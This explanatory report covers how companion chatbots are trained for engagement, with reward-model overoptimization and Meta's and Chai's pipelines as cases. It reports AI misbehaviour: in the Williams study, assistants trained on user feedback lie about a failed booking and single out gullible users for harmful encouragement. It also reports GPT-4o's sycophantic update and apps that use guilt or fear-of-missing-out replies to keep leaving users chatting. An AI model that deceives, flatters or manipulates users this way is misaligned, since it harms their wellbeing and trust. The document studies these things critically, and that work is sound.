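# AI systems built for companionship, art or play: what steers them when there is no task, and how safe they are

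## What it means for an AI system to have no task

Developers build most AI systems to do tasks, such as translating a letter or booking a flight. A task has an end state, and an observer can tell whether the system has reached it. People can therefore agree in advance on a success criterion, which is a test of whether the system did what it was for. People use companion chatbots, art-making systems and many video game characters for company, for pictures and poems, or for play, and these systems have no such end state.

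AI alignment studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, and with these products the intention is hard to pin down. Something else then determines what the system does, such as a measure of how much people use it, a score for differing from earlier output, the patterns in the training data, a character that somebody wrote, or the default behavior of the underlying language model. It is an open question whether this makes such systems a separate problem for alignment, and the answer depends partly on what people mean by "no success criterion".

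A companion chatbot is one that a company offers as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika, which the company Luka created in 2017, is one of the oldest. Luka says Replika has more than 42 million users and promises "ongoing conversation and emotional support". According to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, users choose their companion's looks, hobbies and personality traits. These choices make up a persona, the character that the language model plays.

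XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014, includes a poem generator that works from a photograph the user sends. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) describes how the software detects objects and moods in the picture and turns them into keywords such as "city" and "busy". Each keyword seeds one line, a neural network fits the lines together, and a checker controls how fluently the sentences read. No step checks whether the poem is any good. Human editors did judge some of the poems, which Microsoft submitted to journals anonymously, and the journals printed more than 70. Other art systems are open-ended, meaning they keep producing new things without a final goal.

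In a fantasy game, a language model might write an innkeeper's lines as the player types. The player can ask the way to the castle or gossip for an hour, and both are acceptable uses of the character. Game characters are similar enough to companions that lawmakers have had to define the difference. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, exempts a video game bot only if it cannot discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm and keeps to the game, which rules out asking about the player's divorce, for example.

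### Four places for a success criterion

Even without a task, these systems can have a criterion for success, and it can come from four places. The user may have a purpose, something they came for and can later say they got. Developers need a training signal, the score or comparison they use to adjust the system. The company that runs the product has a business measure, such as sales or returning customers. There may also be a stopping point, a condition under which the system ought to end the exchange.

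A flight-booking bot can have a criterion for success in testing, training and use. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a test in which one language model plays an airline's customer and another plays the booking agent. The test uses a mock database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The customer might ask to fly to a different city, for example. When the customer's requests are finished, the customer model sends a stop signal, and a program compares the database with the one correct final state. The reward is 1 if the two match and the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. Developers can also train on such a reward, and the airline can count how many requests the bot resolves. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) runs a later version of the airline test and still requires the final database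 to match a reference exactly.

To make success this clear, Yao and colleagues rewrote each customer's instructions until only one outcome was possible, and they ran every task in the shopping half of the benchmark more than 40 times to find hidden ambiguities. They acknowledge that an agent can still score 1 if it breaks the shop's policy by processing a return without first getting the customer's consent. So even a well-made success criterion doesn't cover everything people care about.

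We can examine a companion bot in the same four places. Its user has a purpose, perhaps to talk to somebody at two in the morning, but no final state could satisfy it. Replika's App Store page advertises this with the line "Most AI ends at answers." The same page promises nudges toward calling a friend or taking a walk. A user could tick these off one by one, but that would never complete a friendship. The app also has no stopping point, since it is "available 24/7" and starts conversations on its own.

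A companion bot can lack the two criteria that belong to the conversation and still have the two that belong to the company, a training signal and a business measure. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at the companion app Chai trained a model on signs that users would keep talking. They judged the product by retention, an exact measure of the share of users who come back a given number of days after their first conversation.

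Systems can lack a task in different ways. The poem generator stops when it reaches the poem's last line, but getting there doesn't show that the poem succeeded. The innkeeper may be part of a game with quests that the player can complete, but the talk at the bar has no end state of its own. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) defines open-ended environments as those with no fixed end state, time horizon or terminal objective. It adds that no system is absolutely open-ended, because its design and instructions always constrain it.

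### Stand-in measures and what happens when developers push them

Companies cannot count friendship, so they optimize a proxy, which is something they can count, such as visits or messages, and hope goes along with friendship. The usual proxy for companion products is engagement, meaning how often, how long and how much people use the product.

Even engagement is awkward to train on, because it can be measured only after people have used the finished system. Developers therefore often use a reward model, a second model that only scores outputs. They typically show people two replies to the same message, record which one they prefer, and train the reward model to predict the choice. Its scores can then be used to pick the best of several candidate replies or to train the chatbot itself. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes using reward models in this way for the AI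 characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A companion bot may thus be steered by a score that predicts engagement, which is itself a stand-in for good company.

Developers can optimize a stand-in so far that it rises while the real aim falls, which is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed to know the real aim exactly, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. Then they optimized language models against the smaller models' scores and used the gold model to score the results.

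The gold score went up at first and later came down. For the simplest method, in which a language model writes n replies and the reward model picks one, the curve followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain in the gold score, and d is the distance between the optimized system and the original, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard statistical measure). The constant α represents the early benefit of optimizing, and β represents the damage that builds up. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. Bigger reward models and more data raised the peak.

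Part of the explanation is luck. A reward model's score mixes real quality with error, and the highest-scoring reply out of a thousand probably owes some of its score to error. But Gao and colleagues show that well-behaved random error would only slow the improvement, not reverse it. Since they saw a decline, something else must also contribute, such as replies so unusual that the score no longer tracks quality.

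The amount of preference data limits how far developers can safely push reward optimization, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their analysis, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the divergence that the developers allow. Because of the logarithm, adding data helps only a little. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, for example from ten thousand comparisons to ten thousand trillion. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge.

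Both studies could plot the falling curve because they had a gold score. Developers of companion bots can see engagement rise, but they have no agreed gold score that would show when the bot has started to become worse company.

### Task-oriented and social chatbots

Dialogue researchers met this difficulty long before language models. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, the first well-known chatbot, at MIT in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed. Builders of such programs judged them by the Turing test, that is, by whether people mistook the program for a human. From the 1990s on, much of the research went into systems that performed specific tasks, including US government projects for booking airline tickets and planning trips by voice.

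Those systems could succeed or fail, and in 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, worked out how to grade them. Their example is a telephone service for train times. The task becomes a short form with four blanks: departure city, arrival city, part of the day, and departure time. After many calls, the evaluator compares the completed forms with the right answers and corrects for lucky guesses:

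κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of correct entries and P(E) is the share expected by chance. In Walker and colleagues' made-up data, a cautious agent that confirms every detail scores 0.777, and a brisk one that assumes it heard correctly scores 0.555. But the sample call with the cautious agent takes 23 utterances, compared with 10 for the brisk one. Walker and colleagues count length against an agent, and they weight length and success by fitting the weights to users' satisfaction ratings. Most evaluations of task-oriented systems still followed this framework two decades later, according to the survey *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020).

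A chatbot for idle talk has no task to complete, so the only thing left to measure is the length of the conversation. In *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, Gao, Galley and Li (2018) divide dialogue systems into task-oriented and "chitchat" bots. Task-oriented bots should succeed in as few turns as possible, while for chitchat bots more turns are better. Shum and colleagues give the expected number of turns for each kind of system: one for a web search, one to three for a personal assistant, three to seven for a system that completes tasks, and ten or more for a social chatbot.

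The ten-or-more rule came from XiaoIce. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built to satisfy people's need for "communication, affection, and social belonging". Its builders measured success by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges in one sitting. They treated conversation as a series of decisions. At each turn the system picks a reply or one of its skills, and the user's response supplies a reward. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected CPS.

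XiaoIce's builders knew that a bot could inflate its conversation turns per session (CPS) by repeatedly answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?" They therefore averaged CPS over millions of active users and one to six months, reasoning that bored users would leave and not return. The long window also justified features such as weather reports, which cut CPS in the short run but were expected to win users' trust. XiaoIce's average CPS rose from 5 in 2014 to 23 in 2016, and stayed there while its active users grew from 150 million to 660 million. In Microsoft's own user study, conversations between humans averaged 9 turns.

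The defense addresses dull replies but does much less about a bot that people find hard to leave, because heavy use raises CPS whether or not it does the user any good. The comparison with human conversation, 23 turns against 9, has the same weakness because it assumes that longer is better. XiaoIce's longest recorded chat lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and 7,151 turns. The builders set a timeout of 30 minutes per session "for the sake of the user's health", even though it worked against the CPS they were trying to raise.

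### Three answers

Whether the lack of a success criterion makes these systems a distinct alignment problem has three rival answers.

One view is that AI systems without a task pose a distinct problem. Testing and correcting a system require someone who can tell success from failure, and nobody has agreed on what failure would be for a friend or a poem. Nie and colleagues similarly contrast useful assistants, which developers can train on verifiable rewards, with social chatbots, which have "ambiguous and subjective objectives".

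Others would call it ordinary optimization of a bad measure. On this view, a companion bot does have a target, whether that is turns, retention or a reward model's score, and it goes wrong as any system does when developers optimize a proxy too hard. The usual remedies would then apply, which are choosing better measures and optimizing them less hard.

The last answer is that systems without goals are safer. On this view, the danger comes from the single-minded pursuit of an outcome. One example is a theoretical model by Marklund and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, in which an agent optimizing over a large space of outcomes ends in catastrophe with high probability. An AI innkeeper that only chats would have no outcome to pursue, and so no reason to deceive anyone or resist being switched off.

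## How companion chatbots are trained to keep people talking

A companion chatbot may have no goal in a conversation, but the company behind it needs people to keep using the product. In 2023, Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published its method for training chatbots to keep people using them, and Meta published a much larger-scale method in March 2026.

### Chai: a good reply is one the user answers

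On Chai's app, people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The bots in the 2023 experiments ran on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Irvine and colleagues first trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then needed a way to tell good replies from bad ones. Hiring people to rank replies is slow and expensive. According to a blog post by Chai Research, it is also inaccurate, because it is harder to judge whether a reply is engaging than whether it is correct.

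The company's main goal was retention at day 30. Measuring that takes a month, and a bad model could drive users away in the meantime. So the researchers mostly used a faster stand-in, mean conversation length, which is nearly the same measure as XiaoIce's CPS. Irvine and colleagues state their assumption that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and are more likely to come back.

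The training labels came from the same idea. In each conversation, the bot's last K replies got the label 0, for not engaging, and all the earlier ones got 1. With K = 1, a reply counts as good if the user answered it at all. Irvine and colleagues also tried labels based on whether the user pressed the retry button and how many stars the user gave. Labels from behavior are plentiful. According to Chai Research, its models wrote more than 70 million replies a day, users retried about a fifth of them, and about 6 million conversations ended. Users gave stars to only 1% of replies.

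The reward model was a small GPT-2 network that took the recent conversation and a candidate reply as input and estimated the probability that the reply would earn the label 1. The chatbot generated N candidates, usually four, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. This best-of-N method leaves the chatbot unchanged and discards the replies that are more likely to make the user leave.

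The company tested the reward model by randomly giving users the chatbot with or without it. Every tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and with the largest datasets conversations were about 50% longer. Choosing among 16 candidate replies instead of four added roughly another 14%, and the largest gain was 70%. Speed also mattered, since an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

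Irvine and colleagues write in their summary that the 70% "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. But the retention figure came from a separate month-long test in which conversations grew by only 17%. That test compared three reward models, each trained to predict something different, with a chatbot that had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
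|---|---|---|
| The user replies | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

The label that produced the longest chats did the least to bring people back. The margins of error in the last two rows overlap, so the test doesn't clearly show that predicting replies improved retention beyond what avoiding retries had already achieved. Conversation length was supposed to be a quick way to estimate retention, but it ranked the three models in nearly the reverse order. Both are business measures, and the test didn't measure whether increasing either one was good for users.

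### Why a graceful goodbye gets a bad label

Chai Research treats the end of a conversation as one sign of a bad response. This rule does not distinguish a user who left out of boredom from one who enjoyed the chat and went to bed.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 users tell the bot they are going to sleep. It answers 900 of them with "Sleep well!" and none write back. It answers the other 100 with "Wait, there's something I never told you," and 60 write back. With K = 1, all 900 goodbyes get the label 0, while 60 of the 100 hooks get the label 1. A reward model that learns these frequencies will score a goodbye near 0 and a hook near 0.6.

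The chatbot still writes a hook only one time in ten. But if it writes four candidates, the chance that at least one is a hook is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, and the reward model will pick it. With 16 candidates, the chance is about 81%. The share of users who get a hook therefore rises from one in ten to about four in five, without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

This is an inference from the labeling rule, and Irvine and colleagues did not report it as a result. Users sometimes answer "night!", which makes the bot's first goodbye count as a good reply, but the bot's last message still gets a 0. A higher K makes the problem worse. Some of Chai's later reward models counted a reply as good only if two more user messages followed, which penalizes the whole winding-down of a conversation. The retry label doesn't have this flaw, because few users ask for a new version of a goodbye.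 But the combined label also requires a user reply, so it still marks the final goodbye as bad. Other researchers have since run experiments on farewells in real companion apps.

Training chatbots on conversation length can make them less friendly. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), researchers trained chatbots on several signals taken from users' behavior. These signals are easy to collect, and training on some of them improved the bots overall. But signals based on conversation length tended to produce more controversial and unfriendly messages, which can provoke users into replying. Signals based on the sentiment of users' replies or on their reactions tended to produce fewer such messages.

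### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Nie and colleagues trained the model behind Meta's AI characters, starting from the company's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They made 15 versions, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after.

Developers can't train social chat with the verifiable rewards they use for subjects such as math, because no program can check whether a user found a joke funny. They also have no controlled setting for testing a companion on real users, other than releasing it to some of them.

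Developers can measure engagement, but they can't train on it directly. Training adjusts a model's parameters by following the slope of a score, and no one can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the number of people who come back in a week. Nie and colleagues compare their method to climbing a mountain without a map. They sample conversations around the current version of the model, train reward models to estimate which changes would increase engagement, update the model accordingly, and then test it with live users to see whether engagement rose. If the update is too large, the model moves outside the range that the reward models were trained on.

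The main reward model learned from paid annotators, who saw two replies and chose the more engaging one. It gives each reply a score r, and training minimizes this loss:

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the chosen reply scores one point higher than the rejected one, σ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, σ is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training raises the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected one's. A second version of the model takes both replies together and outputs a single number s that indicates which is better. Its loss is −[t log σ(s) + (1 − t) log(1 − σ(s))], where t is 1 if the annotator preferred the first reply and 0 otherwise. The team used only the first version to guide reinforcement learning but used both for evaluation, since a chatbot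 that has learned to exploit one may still do poorly on the other.

Such a model predicts what people find engaging with limited accuracy. In live chats, a reward model trained on earlier data predicted annotators' choices in later batches only 50% to 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. After the team retrained it on the new batch, it reached 63% to 67%. Annotators also often disagreed with each other. In one experiment, training hardly improved the reward model's accuracy measured against a single annotator's labels, but improved it by about four percentage points on pairs where three annotators all agreed.

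Meta also trained models to predict what users would do. One of them estimates p(continue), the probability that the user will write again within ten minutes, and others predict a thumbs-up, a heart, a thumbs-down or written feedback. These models have the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction:

L = −[s log σ(u) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(u))]

Here s is 1 if the user took the predicted action and 0 if not, and u is the model's score for the reply. If the model gives a 90% chance that the user will keep talking and the user does, the loss is 0.11. If the user leaves, the loss is 2.30.

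Like Chai's rule, the p(continue) label counts it as a failure when a user says good night and goes to sleep. The thumbs-up label has the opposite bias. Nie and colleagues found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the bot is saying things like "thank you" and "have a good night", so a model trained on this label learns to score flattery highly. It also learns to score long answers above clarifying questions, because users wait for the final answer before they press the button. And since romantic role-play and image requests get very different shares of positive labels, a model can score well by recognizing the type of conversation without assessing the reply. For these reasons, the team didn't use the user-signal models as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. It used p(continue) and the thumbs-up model only to help rank candidate replies, then trained the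 chatbot to imitate the top-ranked ones.

### Measuring engagement over 15 versions

For each new version, the team ran a seven-day test, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the old one. It measured engagement in two ways:

breadth = average over all users of (days active / days in the test)

depth = total engagement of all users / number of users with any engagement

Engagement in the second formula can be the number of messages a user sends. Take four users who are active on 7, 4, 3 and 0 days of a week and send 200, 30, 10 and 0 messages. Breadth is 14/28, or 0.5, and depth is 240/3, or 80 messages. If the person who sent 10 messages now gives up on the app, breadth falls to 0.39 but depth rises to 115. Driving away casual users can therefore look like progress on depth, which is a good reason to report both. The result of a test is the lift, the percentage by which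 the new version's figure exceeds the old one's:

lift = 100 × (new / old − 1)

The table gives the lifts and win rates for the eight versions after launch. A win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old version's. The prompts came from either the public's conversations or internal ones.

| Version | Win rate, public prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Breadth lift | Depth lift |
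|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved engagement. This is true of breadth and depth separately, but only six versions improved on both, because version 8 fell on breadth (by less than the margin of error) and version 12 fell on depth. The gains are still large for single weeks of testing, though not all of them came from better conversation. In version 10, the characters began sending unrequested pictures whenever the model judged that a picture would enrich the chat, and Nie and colleagues call this the main source of that version's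 gain.

The chatbots also got better at staying in character. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, even though people were deliberately being mildly difficult with the model. So training for engagement doesn't have to make a model worse in other ways, at least when annotators label those qualities too.

### Version 12

Meta released version 12 in November 2024. On prompts from the public, the reward model scored its replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, the highest win rate of any version. On internal prompts, the win rate was only 43.7%. When real users got version 12, depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, and breadth barely changed.

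The overoptimization that Gao and colleagues produced in the laboratory happened here in a product with real users. Meta had pushed the chatbot into kinds of replies that were rare in the reward model's training data and that the model could not score reliably. The team concluded that a new version's win rate, by the reward model's scores, should stay below 65% and ideally around 60%, and that a higher rate is a reason for suspicion.

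The evidence for the 65% limit is thin. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to it, but version 14 was at 68.1% in their own figures and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 was also above 65% and did very well. Version 12 stood out because its two win rates differed by 27 points, compared with 11 for version 14. That gap looks like a better warning sign than the limit, though it too is based on a single failure.

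Capping the win rate doesn't remove every unwanted habit, because some habits don't come from the reward model. In one experiment, the team deleted all emojis before the reward model scored a reply, so emojis couldn't affect the score. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because it was copying and exaggerating the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The team now cleans up the conversations it trains on as well.

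Version 12 was a failure because people used it less. Engagement served as the gold score here, but it is itself a proxy, so the test caught a gap between two proxies. If version 12 had kept lonely people typing until four in the morning, engagement depth would have gone up and the same test would have recorded a success. Meta screened its models for safety violations and had people try to provoke them before release, but Nie and colleagues report no measure of whether the extra conversation left users better off.

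### The same training in general assistants

Other chatbots also learn from their users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training does to an ordinary assistant. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. After each conversation, they converted the simulated user's satisfaction into a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the assistant on these ratings, then repeated the process with the updated model.

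In one setting, users confided in the assistant as if it were a therapist, for example about wanting to go back to drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds the assistant was encouraging drug use, theft and violence. In another, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Admitting the error got bad ratings, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking about the weather in New York.

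The booking result bears on whether systems without a task are a separate problem. Booking is about as clear as a task can be, and anyone who checked the database would have caught the lie at once. The assistant lied anyway because its training rewarded the user's satisfaction rather than a completed booking. This is evidence for the second of the three answers, ordinary optimization of a bad measure. But if a companion's developers suspect that users are happy for the wrong reasons, they have no comparable record to check.

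Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of therapy users who rewarded harmful encouragement to 2%. The assistant learned to identify these users from their descriptions, which hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and treated everyone else properly. In a further check, it could still identify them when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

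Attempts to fix this only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety training data, even as 75% of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behavior, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training often worked better. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies, but the assistant then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to spot.

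The researchers wrote these simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the study doesn't measure how many real people would do the same. Williams and colleagues also concede that their setting for advice on risky choices was unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough to cause the problem, which is reasonable because any product with millions of users will have some who thank it for bad advice. The training optimized only one or two turns ahead, so the assistant didn't need a long-term plan to become manipulative. This weakens the hope that a chatbot without goals of its own would have no reason to deceive.

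### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Five months later something similar happened to ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and on April 28 it began withdrawing it. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

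OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that the model's memory of past conversations can make flattery worse in some cases. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, gives a simpler explanation, that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

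*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimize language models for people's well-being, describes how a model rewarded for affirming people learns to confuse comfort with agreement. A friend can tell you that your fear makes sense and still doubt that your neighbors are spying on you. If users' clicks reward comfort and agreement equally, training doesn't teach the model to separate them.

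Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that OpenAI tried out several candidate versions of ChatGPT before release. It chose one known inside the company as HH because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. HH also did well in tests on prepared questions and in a trial with a small group of users. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off and was too eager to keep the conversation going, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user data and released it. OpenAI had written guidelines that discouraged sycophancy, but its checks before release included no test for it.

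OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases on the basis of such impressions even when the figures look good. But the version it went back to was one of those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic, and the pressure to raise engagement continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in December Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The earlier use of these signals had brought a large jump in daily users, and Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects.

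### Does engagement track enjoyment?

The companies have a plausible defense, which is that people mostly spend time on things they like and delete apps that bore or annoy them. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Publishers and television producers judge their work in much the same way, and it would be patronizing to tell adults that they are wrong about what they enjoy.

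Some of the evidence supports this defense. When Meta's reward model made version 12 worse, users noticed and wrote less. When Chai used a reward model to avoid replies that people would have wanted to retry, more of them were still using its chatbots a month later. Low engagement seems to be a decent sign that people dislike a chatbot. The worry is about chatbots that people like, or at least can't stop using, and for those the defense depends on several further assumptions.

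First, the extra use would have to be enjoyable, and the fact that people who enjoy a chatbot use it a lot doesn't show that it is. Suppose a chatbot's fans talk to it for an hour a day and everyone else for five minutes. If the company adds a trick that makes it awkward to leave, and everyone stays ten minutes longer, the fans still talk the most, so enjoyment and use are still correlated, but nobody is happier. Chai's star ratings are the closest measure in either pipeline of whether people enjoyed a reply. A reward model that picked replies likely to get the full four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, while models that avoided the lowest ratings lengthened them by 9% to 10%. Avoiding bad replies keeps people talking, but it's much less clear that delighting them does. The ratings don't distinguish well between replies, though, since 84%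 of them were already four stars.

The gain would also have to be spread across users. A 10% rise in messages could mean that everyone writes 10% more, or that 2% of users write six times as much while the other 98% carry on as before. A company that looks only at the average can't tell the difference. Given what Williams and colleagues found, the second case is worth checking for.

A user can enjoy every message tonight and wish a month later that they had slept or called their sister. Retention over 30 days covers a longer period than a thumbs-up does, but it still counts a habit the user regrets as a success. Studies of loneliness and wellbeing among companion users address these later effects more directly than any engagement figure can.

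Companies could test the defense by adding a question to experiments they already run. Chai and Meta randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot and compare how much they write. Some weeks later, the companies could also ask both groups whether they are glad of the time they spent. If the people with the more engaging version say yes at least as often, including those whose use went up the most, the defense is well supported. If they say yes less often, the extra messages were not a sign of enjoyment.

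## How companion chatbots handle goodbyes, attachment and distress

When someone says goodbye to a companion chatbot, a company that earns money from engagement would like them to stay. Julian De Freitas, who studies consumers and AI at Harvard Business School, describes this temptation in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Because the user has announced that they are leaving, the app can try to delay them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) investigates how popular apps respond to these goodbyes.

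The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three collections of conversations for 60 sign-offs, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". A goodbye appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older general chatbot, and in about 12% of those in the other two collections. The share rose with the length of the conversation and passed 50% among the longest ones, so the heaviest users are also the most likely to say goodbye.

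### What the apps reply

The researchers then tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with a companion. The researchers followed with a line such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six types.

Replies were manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies. The paper's main figure of 37% (374 of 1,000 replies) covers only the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The figure in an earlier version of the paper was 43%.

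Some of these replies are fairly mild. The most common type, which the researchers call "premature exit", includes "You're leaving already?", something plenty of friends say. But even excluding this type, about a quarter of the goodbyes on the five apps got a manipulative reply.

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. People could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it on a 100-point scale.

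| Type of reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds spent after goodbye | Messages sent after goodbye | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
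| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The sixth type, carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye, made up 3% of the manipulative replies, and the researchers didn't test it. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies belonged to two types. For the quitting experiment, the researchers also used a cooler neutral farewell ("Okay. That's all for now").

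All five replies kept people in the chat for longer. The paper's claim of an increase of "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply, which averaged 3.60, compared with 0.23 after a neutral farewell. The ratio is large partly because at least three-quarters of the people who got a neutral farewell wrote nothing more. The fear-of-missing-out reply was the strongest tactic, adding 82 seconds and a little over three messages. It has a built-in advantage, since anyone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to write back.

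### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues were able to test the companies' defense that people stay because they enjoy themselves by asking participants how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. They looked for feelings that the reply had changed and that were also associated with staying longer.

Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra use. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply. For all five types of reply, anger led people to send more messages and write more words but not to stay longer, which suggests that they told the bot off and then left. This analysis of feelings is weaker than the experiment itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings. Still, it is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can increase engagement without increasing enjoyment.

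The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued, all of which an engagement measure would count as successes. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of the replies were polite, and one person reassured the bot with "You take care of yourself too". About 15% were hostile, including "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

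The remaining experiment compared people who had talked to Jessie for five minutes with people who had talked for 15. The fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well on both, so the tactic doesn't depend on a bond. The result is weak evidence about people who have talked to the same companion for a year, and guilt might affect them much more.

### What it costs the company

In the reading experiment, chatbots that begged users to stay or pretended to grab them by the arm made people more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it, and think the company was liable and deserved to be sued. A company that tracks whether users return the next month may notice this harm to its business and correct it.

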